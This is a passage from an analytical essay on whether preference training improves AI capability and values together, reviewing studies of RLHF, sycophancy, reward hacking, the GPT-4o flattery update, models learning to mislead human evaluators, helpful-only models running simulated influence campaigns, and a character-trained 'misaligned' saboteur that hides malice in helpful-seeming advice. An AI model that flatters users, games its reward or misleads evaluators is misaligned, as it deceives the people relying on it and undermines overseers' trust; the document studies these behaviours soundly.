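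The programming results fit the same explanation. Bai and colleagues took models trained on code and applied RLHF with ordinary conversations. The models did better on a programming test afterward, although the raters hadn't been teaching them to program. The researchers suppose that the models had become better at following instructions in general. Ouyang and colleagues likewise found that InstructGPT could often follow requests in French or answer questions about code, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting, and it answered one of the published questions about code in about half of its attempts.

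Model size explains only part of the disagreement between the two studies. It accounts for the ability that Anthropic's small models lost, and Bai and colleagues suggest that larger networks are less prone to forget old skills when they learn new ones. But InstructGPT's losses also appeared in models far larger than Anthropic's. Both studies also tested on HellaSwag, where preference training lowered InstructGPT's scores and raised those of Anthropic's larger models.

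Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which reduced the performance drops on every test. The HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, although reading comprehension and translation scores stayed below. Raters liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without the added text. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model worked less well, since it lowered reward considerably and never fully restored scores on the two reading tests. These results suggest that the model had lost some of its ability to do these tasks, or its tendency to answer in the form they require, and that training on ordinary text restored part of what was lost.

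The alignment tax can therefore be positive or negative for the same method, depending on the size of the model, the prompt and the test. Bai and colleagues call a negative tax an "alignment bonus", and in their large models it looks mostly like a gain in readiness. Those models were trained on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences together. A model trained only on the helpfulness preferences might have gained just as much, so the bonus doesn't show that learning to refuse harmful requests improved any skill.

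### Preference feedback in two reasoning models

By 2025, developers were training reasoning models in several stages and publishing scores for each, which makes it easier to see what preference feedback adds. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developers first trained it to imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with automatic checks, mainly on mathematics, code, science and logic. Next, they trained it to imitate about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning. The final stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, and only the last 400 used scores from reward models for helpfulness and safety.

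Qwen3's larger models also went through reinforcement learning with automatic checks, then imitation, and finally a broader stage called general reinforcement learning. This last stage covered more than 20 kinds of task and used three sources of reward. Fixed rules checked things like format, a model compared some replies with reference answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the rest.

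Six tests appear in both sets of results. The figures for Qwen3 are for its 32-billion-parameter model, reasoning at length before it answers.

| Test | What decides the score | DeepSeek-R1, before and after the final stage | Qwen3-32B, before and after the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | A model's preference between two replies | 75.6 → 92.3 | 89.4 → 93.8 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | Rules that a program can check | 78.1 → 83.3 | 78.4 → 85.0 |
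| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | Correct option | 93.1 → 92.9 | 91.0 → 90.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | Correct option | 71.2 → 71.5 | 69.0 → 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Correct final answer | 78.1 → 79.8 | 81.9 → 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Tests of the code | 64.6 → 65.9 | 67.2 → 65.7 |

In both models, the final stage improved chat and instruction-following but barely changed knowledge, science and mathematics. DeepSeek-R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, another chat test judged by a model, also rose from 62.1 to 87.6. An earlier round of training with automatic checks had instead raised the model's mathematics score on AIME from 59.0 to 74.0 and lowered its chat score on Arena-Hard from 77.0 to 73.2. A related experimental model that never had a preference stage scored 77.9 on AIME but only 53.6 on Arena-Hard.

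We would expect this pattern if preferences mainly teach a model to respond well to requests, but neither final stage used preferences alone. Qwen3's largest improvement was 15 points on its developers' own test of using software tools, a skill it had practised with feedback from running the tools. Fixed rules probably account for much of the gain on IFEval. Qwen3 had also reached 86.8 on Arena-Hard before general reinforcement learning and the imitation stage that preceded it, so preferences had much less room to help than in DeepSeek-R1.

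The results of DeepSeek-R1's final training stage are harder to interpret than its developers suggest. They describe the gains in code and mathematics as marginal, but the model's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rose from 1746 to 2029, and its score on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code, rose from 44.8 to 53.3. Automatic checks are the more likely cause, because they were used throughout the stage, while preference rewards were added only after the first 1,300 steps. Scores from step 1,300 would show what the preference rewards added, but the published comparison covers only the start and end of the stage.

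Guo and colleagues kept the preference phase short because longer training led to reward hacking. In one run they show, the helpfulness reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces falls. Learning to score higher with the reward model was making the model worse at reasoning, much as the earlier account of strong optimisation would predict. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, they relied on supervised examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

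Qwen3 lost a little ability in maths and coding as its training broadened. Its AIME score fell from 83.8 to 81.4 and its LiveCodeBench score from 68.4 to 65.7 between the end of its training with automatic checks and the finished model. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and they accepted the loss in return for versatility. This resembles an alignment tax, but most of the drop on AIME came in the imitation stage. With extended reasoning switched off, the final stage raised the AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0. Preference feedback may have contributed to the losses, but these figures don't isolate its effect from that of the other training.

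### When the test resembles the training

The biggest gains come on tests that closely resemble the training. On Arena-Hard, a GPT-4 model judges which of two replies is better. DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded replies that a different model preferred in nearly the same kind of comparison. To train the helpfulness reward model, the developers had another of their models, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of replies using Arena-Hard's own prompt format.

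The developers had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times with the order shuffled, dropped pairs with close scores, and made sure that winning and losing replies were of similar length overall. These sensible precautions limit the influence of position and length, but they would not remove any bias toward confident prose or neat formatting that both judges share. A model that learned to write this way would score higher on Arena-Hard without giving better advice.

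InstructGPT has a human version of the same problem, since contractors supplied both the training preferences and most of the ratings used to evaluate the model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also asked raters who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the contractors who had. The researchers also trained reward models on four groups of raters and tested them on a fifth. The reward models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. InstructGPT had clearly learned more than the quirks of a few individuals, but new raters may share the original raters' tendency to overrate confident legal advice.

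Preference tests are still informative, and for much open-ended work they are the only practical measure. A rise on Arena-Hard is good evidence of skill if the judge can tell good replies from bad ones, but weak evidence otherwise. For the baker's question about a second shop, a gain of 17 points might mean that the model gives better advice, or that it gives the same advice more persuasively. A stronger judge would have to audit the advice to tell which, as Christiano suggested.

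Evidence that depends less on taste is limited but fairly encouraging. When customers asked for work based only on material they had supplied, such as a summary of a document, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. People made these judgements too, but they could check each reply against the source. Part of the improvement probably came from the written examples. It is also hard to classify as a gain in skill or in conduct, because a model may invent a detail through poor reading or through a habit of filling gaps.

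### How much could preferences teach?

Preference data is an unlikely source of knowledge because it contains so little information. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit. The helpfulness reward model for DeepSeek-R1 learned from 66,000 pairs, so the choices carried at most 66,000 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. That is three or four typed pages, too little to hold the law of leases, let alone everything else users ask about. As Millidge argued, the reward model must already contain most of the knowledge needed to judge answers before it learns from these choices. Computing budgets support the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took under 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

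A small amount of feedback can produce a lot of skill. Qwen3's training with automatic checks used only 3,995 problems, and in 170 steps it raised the largest model's AIME score from 70.1 to 85.1. Most of what a model gains in reinforcement learning comes from practice, and the labels only need to identify which attempts went well. In principle, a good judge of business plans could improve a model's planning in the same way. But practice helps only while the score remains trustworthy. DeepSeek's developers ran automatic checks for thousands of steps but stopped using preferences after 400 steps, because the model had begun to exploit the reward model. On this evidence, the quality of the judge limits preference training more than the number of judgements does.

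Some evidence suggests that preference feedback can make a model better than the people it might imitate. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write the assistant's side of conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because the test may not represent real work and nobody was trying to make the model fail. The pretrained model might also have sometimes produced equally good replies. A better test of new skill would be to sample many replies from the pretrained model with a good prompt, have an expert pick the best, and compare it with the tuned model's first attempt. If the first attempt consistently won, preference feedback would have taught the model something that prompting and luck could not easily produce.

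The scores for each stage may also understate the influence of preferences, because models learn from other models. DeepSeek-R1's imitation stage reused training data from DeepSeek-V3, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their pretraining web text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Six of the smaller Qwen3 models skipped the four-stage process and learned from the outputs of larger models that had been through it. A good habit that raters taught one model can therefore pass to another that trains on its text, even in a stage that uses no preference feedback. This supports the premise, but a table of stages doesn't show how large the effect is.

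### Where the first premise holds

The premise is strongest for readiness, a model's ability to do what a user asks without elaborate prompting. Preference feedback improves this greatly, and for most users it is a large part of what makes a model capable. In Ouyang and colleagues' sample of customer requests, about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were for the classification and question-answering common in older tests. Preference feedback can therefore make a model much more useful while barely changing its test scores.

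A model's knowledge and its skill at checkable tasks come mostly from pretraining and, in reasoning models, from training with automatic checks, rather than from preference feedback. It is unproven whether preference feedback adds new skill at open-ended work. Raters prefer the replies of models trained on preferences, but they can't always tell whether a reply is better or only more appealing.

This is a problem for the shared-signal reply, because readiness is not purely a matter of capability. A pretrained model that answers the tenant with three more questions may be capable of helping her when it tries. Preference feedback changes what it tries to do, which is a matter of values. So where the premise is best supported, the feedback mostly changes conduct, bringing out a skill that the feedback didn't create.

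## Does feedback that rewards helpfulness produce good values?

The second premise of the shared-signal reply, that the same feedback shapes values, is easy to accept. But the reply is reassuring only if raters tend to favour good conduct when they pick the more helpful of two answers.

### What goes into "more helpful"

Suppose the baker tells a model she is sure a second shop will rescue her sales, and asks it for a plan. A rater comparing two plans may care whether the figures are right, how thorough the plan is, how friendly and confident it sounds, and whether it agrees with her. Getting the figures right is mostly a matter of capability, and friendliness is mostly a matter of style. Thoroughness is partly a matter of values, since a model may write a thin plan because it can't do better or because training has taught it to stop early. Agreement and confidence become matters of values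 when the evidence doesn't support them. If a model would tell a stranger that the plan will probably fail but tells the baker that it looks promising, it is being sycophantic, meaning it sacrifices accuracy to tell her what she wants to hear.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) estimated how much such qualities influence which reply people prefer in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's crowdworker helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts the preferred reply by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each feature on which the two differ. The formula predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices on pairs held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on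 the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted which reply crowdworkers would prefer, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points. The crowdworkers therefore rewarded both honesty and agreement, which is harmless when the user is right but forces a model to trade one for the other when the user is wrong.

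### Do more capable models behave better?

If raters' choices reliably improved skill and conduct together, more capable models should generally behave better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this across 26 chat models. The title means misrepresenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues first collected each model's scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a general capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between the two rankings on a scale from −100% (reverse order) to 100% (same order). For comparison,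 pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | A model judge rates its replies highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its replies | 62.1% |
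| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It commits fewer ethical violations in text adventure games | −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

More capable models tended to be better at knowing what is right and at pleasing people, but did worse on the two tests of propensity, or what models tend to do. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between moral knowledge and propensity, but warn against relying on it without measuring each new benchmark. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was only weakly related to accuracy and was worse in chat models than in base models, which haven't had chat training.

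Base models, which had no preference training, showed nearly the same correlation, −65.6%, so preference training can't be the whole cause of the sycophancy result. This weakens the result as evidence against preference feedback. Larger pretrained models may be better at detecting what a speaker believes and continuing the text to match. Comparisons across models also mix the effects of size, data and developer, so they can't isolate the effect of raters' feedback.

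Later studies have mostly found a weak link between capability and conduct. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and how safely they behaved in its own tests. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty from accuracy by pressuring models to lie, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

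In July 2026, *Safety, or Just Capability?* reported that the correlation between capability and misalignment shrank in magnitude from 0.45 to 0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety was positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged near zero. When capability was controlled for, the developer still accounted for roughly a third to more than half of the differences in safety rank, depending on the measure. A model's conduct therefore seems to depend more on its developer's choices than on its general ability.

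All these figures depend on benchmarks that may not measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that capability benchmarks for the same concept rank models consistently, while safety benchmarks for the same concept don't. A low correlation between "capability" and "safety" may partly reflect how weakly safety scores correlate with each other.

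### When raters prefer agreement

Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether raters prefer a flattering falsehood to the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that agreed with the user. To make the sycophantic replies convincing, they sampled 4,096 and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

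The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored sycophantic replies above corrections without explanations 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections with explanations to sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer corrections with explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, but they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so they had no pride at stake.

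This partly supports the shared-signal reply. Raters are much more likely to prefer a true answer when it is explained well, so a model that learns to explain well can be honest more often without being rated lower. But raters' preference for truth weakens on hard questions, where users most need correction.

A larger study of preference data suggests a smaller problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that earlier work often counted all agreement as sycophancy, although a model should agree with a user who is right. They took 41,783 conversations from three human preference datasets and had a model grade how valid the user's claim was and how far each reply agreed with it. In Anthropic's crowdworker data, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points.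 The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries compared replies for a study of diverse values.

Much, but not all, of this preference appeared where agreement was appropriate. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, such as wrongly insisting that a quarrel was all the other person's fault, the gap in Chatbot Arena rose to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so people slightly preferred less agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way each project asked the question may explain the difference. Chatbot Arena users pick whichever reply they like, while Community Alignment may have led people to think more about values.

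By the covariance rule, training on these two datasets could have opposite effects on how candid a model is when given the same kind of prompt. The researchers examined the choices but did not train models on them, so the size of the effect is unknown. Even the appropriate preferences carry some risk, because a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users in general.

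### When approval rises without accuracy

A model can win approval without being right by being sycophantic or by arguing more persuasively for a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the latter in tasks with known answers. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and they could run the programs on their own tests.

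For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
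|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After RLHF, the first model invented more plausible evidence and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The second wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set of tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before RLHF, so they hadn't become lazy.

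*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the code behind these results. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never received the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The starting model chose option B 88.5% of the time.

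Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and let that model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In a further run, the newer model saw the shortened passages and the reward model saw no passage. The newer model learned little, but it didn't start losing accuracy to gain reward either.

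Chandna and colleagues' replication covers one of the three settings and doesn't include human evaluators. About 30% of the programming problems were also missing part of their text, a less severe fault, and nobody in this exchange reran that experiment with the fault repaired. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that these experiments show how strong it is in ordinary RLHF. The original study's first author told them that the reward model was deliberately shown only part of the passage, because human judges in earlier work hadn't read all of it either.

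The passage results are therefore poor evidence about typical training, but they still illustrate how training can reward only persuasion when neither the model nor its judge has the facts. The corrected run is some of the best evidence for the optimistic side. Its reward model was built from ordinary human preferences, with no answer key, but once it could check the arguments against the text, training with it made the model right much more often. Much of the open-ended work models do falls between these cases, because a rater can check some of the claims in a business plan but not all of them.

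### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules for its models, and popular with users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy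 in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering reply and the thumbs signal adds two. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, flattery lowers the reply's score by 0.4 points, less than half the original penalty. Once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, flattery raises the score. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

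The checks before release also depended heavily on users' approval. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model based on the user data. It has since said that decision was wrong and promised to treat such problems as reasons to stop a launch.

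The episode is strong evidence that feedback which makes a product more popular can make its conduct worse. It is weaker evidence against all preference feedback, because OpenAI says its primary signal had been limiting the bad conduct. Chandna and colleagues make a similar distinction between feedback from users and feedback from annotators. A developer can instruct and pay annotators to check an answer, and they have no personal stake in it.

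### Sycophancy in recent models

Models remained sycophantic in 2026, though to very different degrees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, from older ones such as GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. The share of replies that agreed inappropriately ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst, with some Claude models near the low end. On average, the rate was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised the average rate by about seven percentage points, and GPT-4o Mini's rate by 21.4 points. The messages were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so these rates don't estimate how often models agree inappropriately in everyday use.

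In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured both sycophancy and what people think of it. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with three sets of instructions ("objective", mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic) and compared the results with the model's ordinary behaviour. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the ordinary model was accurate 59.6% of the time, the objective version 81.9% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. So the ordinary model was able to answer more accurately than it did, and a written instruction was enough to make it do so.

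People then used these versions without knowing about the scores. In one study, 200 participants discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and in another, 198 got feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary model. The final emails were about equally good whichever version had helped. Training on these ratings would have favored the other versions over the objective one, even though it was the most accurate.

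However, participants didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model. They seem to have marked down frank disagreement without rewarding extra flattery. Naveed and Fain had told the objective version to stay respectful, but its manner may still have differed from the others in ways unrelated to accuracy, so an equally frank but more tactful adviser might have been rated higher.

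### When helping does harm

Raters make a mistake when they reward flattery, but feedback on helpfulness can produce bad conduct even if every rater is careful. For example, someone may ask how to open a neighbour's front door without a key. A rater judging only helpfulness would rank clear, working instructions highest and a refusal lowest, while a rater judging harm would reverse the order.

Bai, Jones and colleagues found this conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness choices they collected at Anthropic. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of choice did much worse than chance at predicting the other. If the two qualities had been unrelated, it would have done about as well as chance.

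A single score can still cover both helping and refusing if the training data include prompts that call for each. It then has to favour instructions when someone asks for a recipe and a refusal when someone asks for help with a burglary. Requests in between are harder to score. For example, someone who asks how to open a lock may be a burglar or may be locked out of their own home. The model learns to be evasive if raters punish every risky answer, and learns to help burglars if they reward every useful one.

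Pairwise choices also contain little information about how much is at stake. Raters might reject dangerous instructions 95% of the time and a badly garbled recipe just as often. Both would then score three points below the preferred answers, although the dangerous instructions could get somebody hurt. Developers who want harm to count for more have to add that weight themselves.

Developers have good reason to collect separate data on refusals or to use separate rewards. Claude 2's reward model learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from AI judgements, according to Sharma and colleagues, and DeepSeek used different reward models for helpfulness and safety. The feedback still comes from separate sources even if the results are combined into one number. A model could learn all its helpfulness without the judgements that teach it to refuse, as did the "helpful-only" version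 of Claude 1.3 in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

### How much can better raters repair?

A defender of the shared-signal reply can answer that most of these faults come from poor raters, and that a good rater would reward both skill and candour. The theory partly supports this. Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward but doesn't create it. In preference training, a reward that favours agreement reflects the raters' choices, and different choices would have produced a different reward.

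A better judge can reduce sycophancy, but it can only choose among the replies a model gives. Sharma and colleagues took a model instructed to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception, and let different judges choose the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 still chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth reduced this to about 25%, presumably because none of the 4,096 replies to the remaining misconceptions corrected the user.

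Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's prompt also made its choices less sycophantic, though the improvement was much smaller than with the ideal judge. Wen and colleagues found that rewarding correctness made their models more accurate, and that the models misled evaluators far less often when wrong. These fixes work best where somebody already knows the answer, so they are hard to apply to the baker's question.

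Critique assistance is meant for raters who don't know the answer. A model points out possible flaws in a reply, and the rater decides whether they are real. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that such critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. Related methods have a model write tests, divide a task into smaller parts, or debate another model in front of the rater. But Wen and colleagues note that most work on these methods hasn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

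AI feedback based on written principles replaces raters' unstated preferences with explicit rules. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model use a list of principles to criticise and rewrite its own replies, and then to choose between pairs of replies. These choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness, while people continued to judge helpfulness. Crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests in earlier work. The model trained this way was more willing to engage with such requests and explain its objections, and crowdworkers judged it more harmless.

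Grading rules can also introduce a bias toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values that sound entirely good, such as supportiveness and empathy. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model using rules that emphasised each of 20 such values, and using rules that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with rules that emphasised the values and 36.9% with rules that favoured their opposites. The gap had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing.

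That effect is modest, and the researchers chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. The rate of inappropriate agreement with a neutral judge was 37.9%, so the opposing rules lowered it by about a point on average. Written principles make a developer's choices easier to inspect and correct, but a principle that sounds kind can still teach a model to withhold bad news.

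The defender is right that good feedback can teach good conduct, and that much of the damage comes from feedback that could be better. But this answer makes the shared-signal reply much less reassuring. If candour improves only when raters can recognise it and choose to reward it, then its progress depends on their judgement, which is what the pessimists doubted. Sharing a signal with capability doesn't ensure that raters judge well. Raters were also less reliable on harder questions in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, and more capable models will get harder questions.

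Developers have also stopped relying on general helpfulness feedback to prevent sycophancy. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a training reward specifically for reducing sycophancy. A targeted reward may well work, but developers have to choose to add it, and they can make a model more helpful without it.

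## Can a developer change a model's values and leave its capability intact?

On the strong reading of the shared-signal reply, no realistic training can greatly raise a model's capability without improving its values. A developer could refute this in two steps, by training a capable model in the ordinary way and then changing its values with a little extra training that barely reduces its capability. The result would be a much more capable model with worse values. If the second step takes little training and leaves capability nearly intact, a shared signal may explain why capability and conduct improved together in the past, but it doesn't guarantee that they will continue to.

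### Models that don't refuse

Developers already make something close to this for their own tests. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a weapon learns little from a version that won't discuss weapons, so it also tests a "helpful-only" version with little or no training in refusing harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety testing, lists more than one developer that tested such a version.

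Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, then its most capable model, describes a test in which the helpful-only version ran political influence campaigns for several weeks on simulated social media. One campaign was meant to depress turnout for a candidate, and the other to inflame divisions between demographic groups. The simulation banned accounts and limited posting to test whether the model could adapt. At the hardest level, the model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. The fully trained version refused both tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released less than six weeks earlier, reports the same contrast, although that model's helpful-only version was well short of being able to run a campaign by itself.

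So one version of a model can be very good at a harmful task that another version won't attempt. These scores don't show whether the difference in training reduced capability, because a refusal doesn't measure skill. A fair comparison would use a task that both versions are willing to do, such as a mathematics exam. The scores may also overstate the model's skill, since other Claude models played the social media users and the results were near the top of the scale.

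Anthropic's testing relies on the assumption that training a model to refuse has little effect on its capability. The company measures "raw capability" with helpful-only versions, and its biology experts mostly worked with an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 that the company considered representative. If refusal training added or removed much skill, these tests would be a poor measure of the released model's capability.

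But the separation isn't complete. The helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks. Experts also found that it gave optimistic plans, presented guesses as figures and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Anthropic saw some of these faults in other versions too, but thinks they may be worse in this one. If so, a model with less refusal training is also less candid, though nobody was trying to change that.

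### Training a character

Helpful-only versions differ from released ones mainly in what they refuse, whereas character training tries to change an assistant's whole personality, including its apparent values. AI companies use it to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, but they haven't published the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built a public version in *Open Character Training* (2025) and applied it to small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

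The researchers first wrote a "constitution" for each character, a list of about ten first-person statements. Another model then answered a set of prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts in its usual way. The researchers trained the small model to favour the in-character answers over its own. The small model then produced 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and they trained it on those as well.

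The first stage is a form of preference feedback, and the covariance rule suggests why it might barely affect skill. If the two answers differ mainly in character, correctness has little to do with which one is preferred, so training should do little to raise or lower correctness.

The new characters were fairly robust. In one test, the original model answered a question and the trained model continued the conversation. A classifier trained to recognise the 11 characters then labelled each continuation with one of them. Its accuracy, out of 1, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen, so the trained models rarely reverted to the original model's manner.

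Maiya and colleagues measured capability for three of the characters. "Flourishing" tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first, "loving" is gentle and supportive, and "misaligned" is a saboteur that hides malice in advice that looks helpful. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of their five tests.

| Model and test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
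| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science (ARC Challenge) | 59.2 | 56.0 | 58.4 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense (WinoGrande) | 72.6 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, science | 59.0 | 61.3 | 60.5 | 52.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, common sense | 59.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, general knowledge | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
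| Gemma 3 4B, science | 59.0 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, common sense | 61.2 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 61.8 |

The two benevolent characters caused little loss of capability overall. Llama's scores fell slightly on all five tests, by an average of 2.4 points with the flourishing character and 1.3 with the loving one, while the averages for Qwen and Gemma rose. Maiya and colleagues regard only the misaligned character's losses as notable. That seems too generous, because Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, fell by about seven points with both benevolent characters, including the one meant to tell hard truths.

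The misaligned character's losses are harder to interpret. Its constitution calls for advice that sounds helpful but misleads, so its training data contained many subtly wrong answers. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the lower scores may therefore be by design. If the model gives wrong answers on purpose, its scores may understate its capability. But a model that knew the answers and always avoided them would score below the 25% that guessing earns on MMLU's four-option questions, and Llama still scored 53.9%. Llama may have lost some knowledge, or it may have answered wrongly on purpose only some of the time. Qwen lost less than a point on the same test, which shows that a model can take on a malicious character without losing much of its general knowledge.

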